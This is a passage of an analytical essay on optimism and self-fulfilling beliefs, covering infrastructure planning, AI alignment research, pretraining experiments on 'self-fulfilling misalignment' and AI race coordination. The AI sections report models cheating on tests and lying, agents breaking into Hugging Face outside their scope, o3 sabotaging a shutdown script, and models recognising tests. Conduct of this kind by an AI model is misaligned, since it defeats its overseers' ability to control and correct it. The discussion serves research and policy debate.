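The economist Albert Hirschman defended underestimating difficulty in *The principle of the hiding hand* (1967). He describes the Karnaphuli paper mill in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, which opened in 1953 and got about 85% of its raw material from local bamboo. The bamboo then flowered, which happens only once in 50 to 70 years, and died. The managers imported pulp, collected bamboo by river from villages all over the country, cut timber, and began testing faster-growing plants. Hirschman thought the planners would probably never have taken on the project if they had known the bamboo would die.

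He generalised from this and similar cases. Creative solutions always come as a surprise, so people underestimate their ability to solve problems and avoid tasks that obviously require creativity. If they also underestimate the difficulties by about the same amount, the two errors cancel out and they attempt things they are able to do. He called this mechanism the Hiding Hand, after Adam Smith's invisible hand.

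This differs from James's mountain leap because the planners' belief that the mill will be easy never becomes true. The optimism only gets them started. By the time they need their ingenuity, they have lost the belief, and they keep going because they have already spent so much. In a sense, the mill's success still depends on the optimism, since a mill that nobody builds can't succeed, but the same is true of every foolish project that optimism launched. To defend the optimism, Hirschman has to show that the projects it starts are usually worth starting.

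Flyvbjerg and Sunstein tested this using 2,062 large infrastructure projects from 104 countries, dating from 1927 to 2013. If Hirschman was right, benefits should usually have exceeded forecasts by more than costs did. On average, costs were 39% above forecast and benefits were 10% below. Of the 327 projects with figures for both, only 22% had extra benefits that outweighed the extra costs. Railways did especially badly, with costs 40% above forecast and passenger numbers 34% below. Hirschman also expected planners to learn from experience and need less self-deception over time, but cost overruns did not shrink over the decades, and benefit shortfalls grew.

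There are exceptions, such as Denmark's Great Belt bridge, which cost 45% more than planned and brought in 90% more benefits. Hirschman had studied only eleven projects, and his mill may not have been a success. Flyvbjerg (2018), in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, notes that even his critic Lavagnon Ika calls the mill a disastrous failure.

Ika defends Hirschman in other respects. In *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance*, Ika (2018) analysed 161 World Bank-funded projects and found that the Hiding Hand prevailed. He also accuses Flyvbjerg of ignoring costs and benefits over a project's whole life, as well as the unplanned effects that interested Hirschman most. Flyvbjerg replies that Ika's figures come from project supervisors, who rated projects from memory on a seven-point scale where four of the seven answers counted as success. People who run projects tend to remember them favourably,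 so Ika's data are weaker than Flyvbjerg's. On the missing benefits, Flyvbjerg cites a review of transport projects in which wider benefits, where they existed, typically added 10 to 20%. That would roughly make up for the average shortfall in benefits, but not for the average cost overrun of 39%.

But Flyvbjerg and Sunstein's figures do not show that most of these projects were mistakes. Across the 327 projects, costs averaged 1.53 times the estimate and benefits 0.89 times. If planners had expected to spend 100 and gain 200, a project with those averages would cost 153 and bring in 178, so it would still be worthwhile. It would lose money only if they had expected benefits below about 172. The data also cover only projects that somebody decided to build, while Hirschman worried about good projects that realistic planners would turn down. The evidence refutes his claim that the two errors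 typically cancel out, but it remains unclear how much the world has gained from projects that only optimists would start.

Even so, the Hiding Hand is a bad policy, because it encourages confidence in deciding whether to build, when accuracy is most useful. Hirschman adds that the difficulties should not appear too soon, because people fight hardest for a project once they have committed their money and prestige. In effect, he hopes contrary evidence will arrive too late to do much good. The optimists also rarely pay for the overruns. In *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance*, Flyvbjerg quotes Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, who explained a huge overrun on a transit terminal by saying that the first budget is "really just a down payment" and that the idea is to "start digging". If Brown and his colleagues knew the real cost, they were not thinking wishfully, and only the taxpayers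 held a false belief. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein suspect that honest optimism and deliberate understatement often blend, and they propose rewarding forecasters for accurate forecasts and penalising them for inaccurate ones.

### Confidence that works and confidence that pleases

Economists have also asked whether overconfidence can benefit the overconfident person. Compte and Postlewaite's "Confidence-Enhanced Performance" (2004) assumes that people perform better when they feel confident. It concludes that some bias, such as crediting one's successes to ability and blaming failures on bad luck, makes a person better off. Brunnermeier and Parker's "Optimal Expectations" (2005) reaches a similar conclusion from a different assumption, that people enjoy looking forward to good things. In their model, people hold the beliefs that best balance the pleasure of optimism against the harm from the bad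 decisions it causes.

A made-up example shows how the models differ. A woman is invited to give talks. A successful talk pays her 100 and a failed one pays nothing. Preparing for a talk costs her between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely. She knows this cost before she decides, and accepts if it is less than 100 times her credence that the talk will succeed.

In Compte and Postlewaite's model, her confidence affects the talk. Suppose her chance of success is 0.51 + 0.15x, with the slope of 0.15 taken from the experiment on guessing ages. Her self-supporting credence is then 0.6, which earns her an average of 18 per invitation. If she is somewhat overconfident, at 0.73, she earns 18.6, because her better talks more than make up for the unprofitable invitations she accepts. Above a credence of about 0.86 she earns less than she would with an accurate credence, and if she is certain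 of success, she earns only 16.

She would do much better if her confidence did not affect which invitations she accepts. Suppose an agent who knows her well accepts invitations for her, and she walks on stage certain of success. Her chance of success is then 0.66, so the agent accepts whenever the cost is below 66, and she earns an average of 21.8. In this example, separating the decision from the performance is worth over six times as much as the best amount of overconfidence.

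Now suppose, as in Brunnermeier and Parker's model, that her confidence has no effect on the talk and her chance is always 0.6. She enjoys anticipating success, and each extra percentage point of credence gives her pleasure worth 0.1 per invitation. If she raises her credence from 0.6 to 0.7, she also accepts talks that cost between 60 and 70 to prepare. She loses an average of 5 on each, but they make up only a tenth of her invitations, so she loses 0.5 per invitation and gains pleasure worth 1. The result is general, because slight optimism only leads people to accept things that are almost worth doing, so they lose very little, while the pleasure starts at once.

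The optimism in this second example is pure wishful thinking, since it does nothing to make the talk succeed. She is still better off because her week is more pleasant, just as the widower may be better off with his consolation. But the model leaves out anyone who relies on her, such as organisers who spend money on a large hall because she sounds sure of herself. Compte and Postlewaite's speaker has a better case for optimism, but at a credence of 0.73 her chance of success is about 0.62, so most of her extra confidence is also an error, although it benefits her.

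Overconfidence that helps people succeed is hard to distinguish from wishful thinking. *A Test of Confidence Enhanced Performance* compared American college debaters' predictions with the results of their rounds. Compte and Postlewaite's model implies that debaters may remain biased as they gain experience, even though their predictions become more accurate. But debaters who like to think well of themselves could show the same pattern, so we can't tell from it whether confidence won them any rounds. To find out, researchers would have to change the debaters' confidence and see whether this affected the judges' decisions.

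### Arranging the evidence

When we ask whether contrary evidence would change someone's belief, we assume that he hasn't chosen which evidence he will get. Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, imagines an extreme case in which someone does choose. Suppose that you are prone to thyroid cancer and find a lump in your neck, which could be an early sign of cancer or a harmless cyst. You arrange for somebody to make 100 copies of you with the same memories and surroundings, except that in every copy the lump is a cyst. Afterwards, you can't tell from your experience whether you are the original or a copy. If you are equally likely to be any of the 101 people, then given your evidence, your lump is now at least 99% likely to be harmless.

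You have become confident of something welcome without affecting your lump or learning anything about it. Schwarz calls such schemes "epistemically indefensible". He uses them to argue against the rule that a rational person always proportions belief to present evidence, because someone who followed the rule could comfort themselves this way. On his view, you should keep believing what you knew before the copying, including that you are the person who found the lump, and stay worried. You planned everything that happened, so none of it was news to you.

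He also argues that the rule would lose you money. Suppose a simpler version of the scheme makes one copy of you. Beforehand, you pay 90 cents for a ticket that is worth a dollar if you ever went to school. Afterwards, you think you are just as likely to be the copy, who never went, so you sell the ticket back for 60 cents. Anyone who knew you follow the rule could have predicted that you would lose 30 cents.

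An evidentialist might answer that the copying deprives the person copied of information, and that people who lose information inevitably become less accurate. Most of the 101 people would even be right to think their lump harmless. But the person who ordered the copies wanted to know about the lump he already had, and the copies' good health doesn't help him. Schwarz replies that this person need not become unsure who he is, because he could keep his earlier beliefs.

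Schwarz's principle is roughly that you should not change a belief in response to information you had already judged irrelevant to it, which might seem to forbid James's climber from becoming confident on a ledge where he has learned nothing new. Schwarz mentions that self-verifying beliefs may need an exception, but doesn't pursue this because his examples don't depend on it. The climber's case differs from the lump case in a way that would justify the exception, since confidence may help him across, but making copies can't shrink a tumour.

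People often arrange their own evidence. A company founder may sincerely say that she would drop her plan if her advisers objected to it. But if she chose them because they liked the plan, their approval is very weak evidence that the plan is good, and she should ask someone who declined to advise her.

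## Researchers' hope that AI alignment is solvable

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems, including ones more capable than people, pursue what their developers and users intend. Some researchers fear that if this work fails, an AI system could escape human control and even kill everyone. They badly want the problem to be solvable, and their jobs make little sense unless it is, so, like the founder who chose advisers who already liked her plan, they have to be careful in weighing the evidence.

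"Alignment is solvable" can mean that a workable method exists, or that people will find one and use it in time. Belief has no effect on whether a method exists. A mathematical conjecture either has a proof or doesn't, whatever mathematicians think, though nobody will find a proof if everyone stops looking. Finding and using a method takes people, money and time, and how much of these are committed may depend on what people believe. So James's argument applies at most to the claim that people will solve the problem in time.

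### Whether a method exists

Jan Leike leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he writes that alignment increasingly looks solvable. He had worried that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks, might teach models to pursue goals of their own and hide them. Some early models with a lot of this training cheated on programming tests or lied often, and in 2025 he wrote a nervous internal memo about it. He now says the memo didn't age well.

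His main evidence comes from automated audits. One language model tries to make another misbehave by putting it in a tempting situation, such as one where it will soon be shut down unless it harms people. A third model judges the result. By this measure, the Claude models that Anthropic released in September and November 2025 behaved much better than those it released in May. Leike reports that OpenAI's and Google's models improved too. The audits would be misleading if models behaved well only because they could tell they were being tested. But when Anthropic removed some training data that had made one model better at spotting tests, the model became worse at spotting them and behaved better.

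Leike also says that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what today's models do. Nobody knows how to check a system whose actions people can't follow. His plan is to avoid facing that problem directly by building a model that people can trust and that is as good as they are at alignment research, which can then work out how to align more capable systems. He argues that if humans could find a way to align a superintelligence, a human-level automated researcher could find it too. This argument assumes that a method exists and addresses only who could find it.

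A reader who replied to Leike's essay raises another difficulty. Human scientists correct one another because they work separately and make different mistakes. If copies of one model do most of the research, they may all make the same subtle mistake, with no independent researcher to notice it.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, agrees that current models are mostly well aligned, but he is more worried about future ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he points out that misbehaving models have so far been easy to catch because they write out their bad reasoning where people can read it. At the beginning of 2024, he estimated the odds of three ways that training could go catastrophically wrong. He has since lowered his estimate for the one he always thought least likely, that learning to predict text would by itself produce a misaligned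 model, from 5–10% to 1–5%. He gave the highest odds, 20–25%, to training models on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, because such tasks reward gathering money and influence. This still worries him most, and because companies have not yet done much of it, he sees the good news of the past two years as weak evidence about the danger.

Leike and Hubinger wrote these essays before July 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) reports that METR, which evaluates AI systems, called this a "misalignment incident". One agent wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, but that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it, so they should continue. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* describes an OpenAI researcher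 known online as Roon as "spooked". The incident makes good audit results weaker evidence of good behaviour in practice. But because investigators could read the agents' reasoning, it happened in what Leike calls easy mode, so it doesn't show that alignment is unsolvable.

Großmann argues that alignment is not solvable even if people agree on what they want from an AI system, and he doubts they can agree. He cites proofs that no general procedure can certify that a sufficiently complex system will behave as specified in every situation. Monitoring a system while it runs has similar limits, and training can only reward imperfect stand-ins for what people want. Making failures rare is not enough, because a system that fails once in a million uses will fail a hundred times a day if people use it a hundred million times a day.

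In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) reached a similar conclusion earlier. He complained that researchers were trying to control highly capable machines without first showing that this was possible. He argued that people can make AI safer but never completely safe, and that partial safety isn't enough when the risk is extinction.

These arguments are mostly about guarantees. Computer scientists have proved that no single procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop running, but programmers can show that many particular programs do stop. Großmann accepts that his worst-case results don't rule out success with restricted systems. He and Leike could both be right if there is no general guarantee but people can still build an automated researcher that is trustworthy enough. They would then disagree about how much risk to accept, not about whether a method exists.

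Yampolskiy quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which turned to AI alignment in about 2003. Yudkowsky distinguishes proving that something is impossible from not seeing a way to do it. The distinction also counts against confident optimists, since they can imagine a method without having one.

### Whether people will find it and use it in time

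In the same passage, Yudkowsky says it is more likely that the problem is solvable but nobody will get around to solving it in time. *No, alignment isn't solved*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell holds a version of this view. Russell thinks safe AI is possible, but that companies won't build it without regulation, because they would have to make their systems millions of times safer to meet the standards society applies to nuclear reactors. The essay *alignment is proven tractable* is optimistic about instilling values in language models, but also warns that commercial pressures don't seem to push companies towards choosing good values.

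Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, has written that the existential risk from misalignment is "very elastic to how much people try". He thinks that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce it to 7%. If he is right, the outcome depends strongly on effort. But James's argument also requires that believing in success makes people try harder, which is a separate question.

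Suppose there is a 0.8 chance that a workable method exists. If it does, suppose researchers who make little effort have a 0.2 chance of finding it and getting companies to use it in time, and researchers who make a great effort have a 0.7 chance. The overall chance of success is then 0.16 with little effort and 0.56 with great effort. Faith cannot raise it above 0.8, because faith cannot change whether a method exists.

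### What optimism does to effort

Hope may bring people and money into the field, since few people choose a career or make a donation they expect to be useless. But optimism can also lead people to leave. Transformer reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety in December because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He thinks current methods will be enough, because AI has improved smoothly and researchers can learn from repeated failures.

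In the example above, suppose that people work hard when they think success is possible but uncertain, and do little when they think it is hopeless or assured. A field that gives itself a 0.56 chance of success then works hard and has that chance, while one that gives itself a 0.16 chance does little and has that chance. Both credences support themselves, as the threshold climber's two credences do. But a field that is certain of success also does little, so its chance is only 0.16 and its certainty defeats itself, as the complacent student's does.

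This makes people more passive than they need to be. Somebody who knows that hard work would raise the chance of success from 0.16 to 0.56 has an excellent reason to work, even if the chance is low now. The difference that work makes ought to motivate her, not the chance of success. She has no reason to work if she thinks the risk will be 50%, or 1%, whatever anyone does, but she does if she thinks work could reduce it from 50% to 40%. Optimism that effort helps therefore encourages people to work, while optimism that things will turn out well anyway discourages them.

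Even the second kind of optimism seldom implies that further work is pointless. In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. With about eight billion people alive, reducing a 5% risk to 4.5% would save 40 million lives on average. Garriga-Alonso's decision makes sense only if he thinks the remaining risk is much smaller than this, or that more speculative research would barely reduce it.

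Worry can also attract effort. Hubinger wants researchers to deliberately build small models that show the dangerous behaviour he expects, partly because evidence that the hard problems are real would help convince the rest of the world to invest in solving them. This is almost the reverse of James's advice to the climber, who already knows he is in danger, whereas governments and investors may not yet realise that there is a problem to solve.

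Alignment differs from the train robbery because individual efforts add up. A passenger who resists alone gets shot, but a researcher can make progress even if most people do nothing. Her own belief hardly changes the overall chance of success. If her career would lower the risk of extinction by one in a million, it would save 8,000 lives on average, and she doesn't have to trust anyone or expect success for the work to be worthwhile. She may need hope to get through the bad weeks, but like the smoker, she can hope without thinking success is likely.

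Optimism may do more harm by influencing the people who decide when to build more capable systems. Suppose researchers need five years to find an alignment method, but companies will take only four and a half to build systems too capable for people to oversee. If optimism attracts enough researchers to shorten the search to four years, they finish in time. But if it also persuades companies to build those systems a year sooner, the method arrives six months late. Leike himself warns that AI systems have begun to automate AI research, and that this may leave little time to work out how to align a superintelligence.

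Großmann fears a different kind of delay, in which governments wait for a solution to alignment that never comes and put off measures they already need, such as making institutions more resilient and holding people responsible for what their AI agents do. He quotes MIRI's position that AI development should stop until the alignment problem is solved, and objects that this treats alignment as something to solve once and for all. But MIRI's proposal doesn't require optimism, since someone who doubts that the problem is solvable has even more reason to want development to stop.

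### The argument over "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky published a post announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "Death with Dignity". The title was partly an April Fool's joke, but the argument was serious. He thought humanity would almost certainly fail to align AI, and he worried about how people would stay motivated, since doubling a tiny chance of survival still leaves a tiny chance. He suggested they aim to help humanity "die with dignity", and measured dignity by how much someone improves the log odds of survival.

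On this scale, raising the chance from 1% to 2% counts for about as much as raising it from 50% to 67%, because each change roughly doubles the odds. A researcher with almost no chance of saving the world can therefore still make visible progress. The scale's purpose is to make small gains feel larger. It doesn't change which of two projects is better when she knows how much each would raise the chance from the same starting point.

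Yudkowsky was mainly warning against wishful thinking. A researcher who concludes that the situation is hopeless may feel free to assume something convenient, such as that companies will cooperate or that a simple training method will work. After one such assumption, it is easy to make more. Suppose she makes five, each with an independent 30% chance of being true. The chance that all five are true is about 1 in 400, so a plan that depends on them will almost never matter. Yudkowsky wanted people to keep thinking about the world as they believe it is, and to be ready in case part of their gloomy picture turned out to be wrong.

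Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepts the strategy but dislikes the slogan, which to him suggests a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting. He prefers "play to your outs", a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is losing badly works out which cards could still save her, her "outs", and plays as if she might draw one, though she knows she will probably lose. Ladish says that hope for a wonderful future helps him get up in the morning, and that he can keep that hope while facing grim probabilities.

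Ladish admits that his slogan could also encourage the mistake that Yudkowsky warns against. He answers by distinguishing comfortable assumptions from things that must go right for anyone to survive. If survival requires both understanding how AI systems work inside and persuading companies to slow down, a researcher may sensibly work on understanding AI systems while doubting that companies will slow down. If they don't, her work is useless, but so is everyone else's. It would be a mistake for her to assume that companies will slow down if people could survive without it.

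Neither writer recommends faith in James's sense. They agree that researchers should keep their estimates accurate, but disagree about which way of thinking will keep people working. The answer probably differs from person to person. Some readers of Yudkowsky's post expected it to demoralise people, while one wrote that it had finally convinced him to try to solve alignment. Learning that the experts had no plan motivated him more than encouragement would have.

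### Predictions that train the models

Beliefs about AI may also affect AI systems without changing how hard anyone works. Language models first learn to predict huge amounts of text, a stage called pretraining, and developers then train them further to act as helpful assistants. The pretraining text includes novels about murderous machines and technical papers about how AI systems might deceive people. A model trained to continue such text might behave like the AIs described in it when a developer tells it that it is an AI. Researchers call this "self-fulfilling misalignment".

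In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by training four versions of a small model from scratch. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same text without documents about AI. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus computer-written stories, news articles and research papers about AI, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents showed AIs misbehaving in one case and behaving well in the other.

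They then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model designs its successor and can either give it the goals its developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The researchers had written documents to match 2,671 of the scenarios. They wrote none for the other 1,503, to see whether the effect carried over to new situations. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

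| Pretraining text | Scenarios with matching documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Documents about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| AI misbehaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| AI good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Extra stories about misbehaving AIs raised the rate of misaligned actions by six points on the matching scenarios and not at all on the others. After post-training, the model that had received them misbehaved less often than the one trained on ordinary text, perhaps because early exposure makes bad behaviour easier to train away. Examples of good behaviour had a much larger effect, which lasted through post-training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the post-trained model that had received them chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model with good examples did slightly worse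 on tests of general ability.

The experiment is therefore better evidence that descriptions of good behaviour help than that warnings do harm. Removing all the documents about AI did lower the rate, but it removed neutral discussion as well as warnings. Many of the helpful documents also described an AI considering the harmful action before rejecting it, so they too contained something like a warning.

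The tests were also simple. A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so rates of 45% and 51% don't suggest a strong tendency either way. The researchers had the resources to train each version only once, and a model this small cannot carry out a complicated deception. Training on documents that resemble a test may also teach a model to do well on the test. Großmann cites an experiment in which models that had read about evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. The results on the 1,503 other scenarios make this explanation less likely, but those scenarios used the same two-choice format.

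Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found that such effects can be fragile. They trained one model on about 3,000 synthetic documents that linked being a helpful AI with compassion for animals, and another on questions with compassionate answers. On a 26-question test of reasoning about animal welfare, the first model scored 77% and the second 40%. The comparison favoured the first model, which had about 27 times as much text to learn from. Its advantage disappeared after a further 5,000 training examples on unrelated subjects. Tice and colleagues used about a thousand times as much added text, which may be why their effect survived post-training.

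Brazilek and Tidmarsh's documents come close to James's idea. They stated that AI systems trained to be helpful, honest and harmless naturally develop empathy for animals. Nobody had established this, and Brazilek and Tidmarsh included the claim to help make it true of the model trained on the documents. But no person had to believe it, since a pessimist could also have written the claim, trained the model and measured the result.

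The direct channel therefore gives researchers little reason to be more hopeful. A novelist who expects AI to be harmless can still write about a murderous robot, and a model trained on his book learns only from what he wrote. A single author also contributes almost nothing. A 5,000-word article is about 7,000 tokens (words or fragments of words). Tice and colleagues added roughly five billion tokens of misbehaviour during pretraining to raise the rate by six points. If the effect were proportional, the article would raise it by less than a hundred-thousandth of a point. It would make more sense for developers to add good examples than for researchers to stop publishing warnings.

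The effect may also weaken as models improve. Hubinger suggests that today's misbehaving models often act like AIs in fiction, with dramatic threats and blackmail. More capable models might instead follow their own best guess about how a real superintelligence would behave. Stories, and how optimistic they are, would then matter less.

### Which hopes pass the tests

The belief that a method for aligning AI exists fails the first test for a hopeful belief, because nobody's confidence affects whether there is one. Researchers should judge how likely it is from ordinary evidence. Leike's audits provide such evidence for systems that people can still understand, but little for systems that they can't. A researcher who is sure there is a method because she couldn't bear the alternative is thinking wishfully, but one who thinks a method is worth looking for may not be.

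A researcher can reasonably believe that her work will improve the odds. The simple changes to training that Leike describes reduced misbehaviour, and Tice and colleagues reduced it by adding documents. This is independent evidence that alignment work has some effect, so her belief is not really ahead of the evidence, and she doesn't need James's argument to justify it. She would go too far if she concluded from this that the problem will be solved. Similarly, a developer who adds good examples to a model's training has experimental grounds to expect better behaviour on tests like those the researchers used, but not to expect a system that he can safely leave alone.

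Near-certainty that people will solve alignment in time is harder to justify than hope. The outcome depends on effort, but optimism seems to encourage some people and relax others, and nobody has measured which effect is larger. People who are certain also find it hard to set their certainty aside when making decisions it doesn't improve, above all whether to build a more capable system before researchers know how to oversee it. A hopeful researcher can go on working through years of disappointing results, as a gritty author goes on submitting papers. But the executive who decides when to build needs to take his doubts seriously, as Clifford's shipowner should have done before sending his ship to sea.

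Leike's optimism holds up fairly well against contrary evidence. He was nervous when the models behaved badly, changed his mind when they improved, and says plainly that the hard part is unsolved. But he works for a company that profits from AI and ran the audits itself. If he is wrong about more capable systems, people who never used them may be harmed. A company could partly meet this objection by letting outsiders run the audits and by writing down, before it trains a more capable system, which results would make it stop.

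## Policymakers' belief that coordination on AI will hold

An executive who doubts that her next system is safe may still build it if she expects a competitor to build one anyway. Governments reason the same way about rival governments. People who want slower AI development therefore often hope for coordination, in which rival companies or states hold back together. Trust can help produce that restraint if the rivals are playing an assurance game, but not if they are playing a prisoner's dilemma.

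### Restraint in numbers

Suppose two rivals each choose between racing and restraint, such as delaying any system they can't yet oversee. The table uses illustrative numbers to show what each outcome is worth to one rival, and the other faces the same choice.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 7 | 4 |

If a government has credence *x* that its rival will hold back, restraint is worth 10*x* on average and racing is worth 7*x* + 4(1 − *x*), or 4 + 3*x*. Restraint is better when *x* is above 4/7, or about 0.57. As on James's train, trust leads to cooperation only if both sides have enough of it. If each government is only 50% sure that the other will hold back, both race, and each concludes that it was right to doubt the other.

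Trusting the other side makes sense here only if the odds that it will cooperate are slightly better than even, because misplaced trust lowers the payoff by 4 (from 4 to 0), while misplaced suspicion lowers it by only 3 (from 10 to 7).

If inspections give the lone restrainer enough warning to recover some ground, its payoff rises from 0 to 3. The threshold then falls to 1/4, so governments that are 50% sure of each other's restraint will hold back.

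If racing alone is worth 12, however, racing is worth 4 + 8x, and restraint is better only if *x* is above 2. That is impossible because a credence cannot exceed 1, so the game is now a prisoner's dilemma. Raising the lone restrainer's payoff to 3 no longer helps, because racing still earns more whether the rival restrains (12 against 10) or races (4 against 3). So people who seem to disagree about whether to trust a rival may actually disagree about how much the rival would gain by racing alone.

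### What a lone racer would gain

Chatham House, a London think tank, describes the main goal of the competition as AI so capable that its owner would have a strategic advantage no rival could match. If governments are right to expect such an advantage, racing alone is worth far more than 12.

In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the American law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that a lead would be worth much less. The space race ended with the Moon landing, but competition in AI has no finish line, and knowledge spreads quickly. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering, without explaining its methods. The release showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a similar model four months later. If rivals can copy this fast, each side gains less by racing alone and loses less by holding back alone,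 which makes restraint easier.

Arbel and Tokson admit that some leads last for decades, as with stealth aircraft and the machines that make advanced chips, because these depend on factories and practical skill that are hard to copy. An AI system that can improve itself is a harder case for them, since its owner's lead might grow. They doubt it would, because returns usually diminish and hardware and electricity would remain scarce. But their examples of copying all involve systems that people improved, so the examples are weak evidence about systems that improve themselves.

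Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, argue that AI competition between countries is closer to a stag hunt, because one country can use an AI model without stopping another from using it. That is a good reason to expect gains from trade, but it doesn't show that the competition is a stag hunt. Two armies can run the same software, yet any military advantage one of them gets from it comes at the other's expense. Babic and Wong are more convincing about mistakes, such as overestimating a threat and escalating in response, since neither government wants to start a war by accident.

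The film *Rebel Without a Cause* illustrates a true race. Two teenagers drive towards a cliff, and the first to swerve loses, but if both keep going, both die. A driver who is confident that the other will swerve has a reason to keep going, so trust has the opposite effect from the one James wanted. A government that believed AI competition worked like this would want to seem reckless, and would treat a rival's promise of restraint as a reason to press ahead.

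Other sceptics think that the two sides face different payoffs. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a National Institute for Public Policy paper, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) expect China to sign an agreement and break it. They argue that American courts would hold American companies to a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that its own members ignored it. China is also behind in the most capable models and the chips that run them, so it would gain by slowing everybody else down. On this account, the United States could never race secretly and China's payoff for racing secretly is above 10, so more American trust would only increase what China gains by cheating.

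The main evidence that coordination would fail is China's record on trade agreements and the Soviet Union's on arms control. This is a good reason to doubt that China would keep an inconvenient promise, but a weaker reason to doubt that it would cooperate against a danger it shares. Dodge and Hochberg describe such a danger, citing tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model, when not instructed to allow shutdown, sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. Yet they conclude that the United States should go as fast as possible.

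If a rushed system may escape its makers' control, racing alone is worth less. Suppose that racing alone is worth 12 if the system stays under control and 0 if it doesn't, and that the chance of losing control is 30%. The lone racer then expects 8.4, which is less than the 10 from mutual restraint, so the game is an assurance game again. A government that is sure it can control whatever it builds therefore has more reason to race.

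### Talk that starts a race

Some researchers think that officials help create an AI race by talking about it. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, warned that the story of a race, as well as a real one, could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and increase the risk of conflict. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, described how talk of a race can feed itself. American companies tell Washington that whoever leads in AI will dominate the world. Chinese leaders hear this too, and if they believe it, they have a strong reason to try to catch up. American officials then cite China's efforts as proof that the warning was right.

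Arbel and Tokson call the race metaphor a "hyperstition", a belief that makes itself true through the actions it inspires. They connect it to the security dilemma in international relations, in which one state's defensive measures look threatening to another, which responds in kind, leaving both less safe.

Merton's self-fulfilling prophecies begin with a false account of the situation, and some evidence suggests that this one did. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI as capable as people at most tasks. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through industry.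 The government also hasn't made a concerted effort to centralize the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would require.

However, the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, have said they want to build AGI. The article is also not independent of the earlier warning, because its author wrote the paper behind it with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could be self-fulfilling.

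It is harder to show that talk has made China race. Werner points out that China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and announced a $47.5 billion fund for its chip industry. But these steps followed American restrictions on selling chips to China, so China may have been responding to them rather than to speeches. Rivalry could also cause both the talk and the racing, just as the Venice traveller's promise caused both his trip and his belief that he would make it. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh acknowledged that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes in strategy.

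The most direct evidence for this mechanism is a single remark reported in Transformer's article. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan in 2025. A Chinese participant told a meeting there that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures.

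In the illustrative game, race talk could work in two ways. It could lower each side's trust, say from 0.6 to 0.5, which is enough to turn mutual restraint into mutual racing. If trust was only 0.2 to begin with, lowering it would change nothing. Race talk could also convince officials that racing alone is worth 12 when it is really worth 7, and they would then race regardless of what they expected the rival to do. Believing that the other side will race can help make it true, but believing that the winner will dominate for good doesn't make the prize any larger, so the two countries could end up racing for a prize that doesn't exist.

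Switching to talk of cooperation is not enough to solve the problem. If the other side is already racing, a government that changes its language and its policy restrains itself alone and gets a payoff of 0.

### What companies have promised

AI companies face a similar choice. Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It rewrote this policy in February 2026, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

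The new policy makes sense in terms of the example. A company level with its rivals loses its place if it stops alone, but a company far ahead can stop for a while and still lead. If a lead raises the value of lone restraint from 0 to 5, restraint beats racing whatever the rival does, and the company doesn't have to trust its rival. But two companies can't both be far ahead of each other. If every company adopted this policy, they would never all pause together, and if the leading companies were close, none would pause.

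In September 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate on the pace of progress, and for global cooperation. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators without waiting for others. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment.

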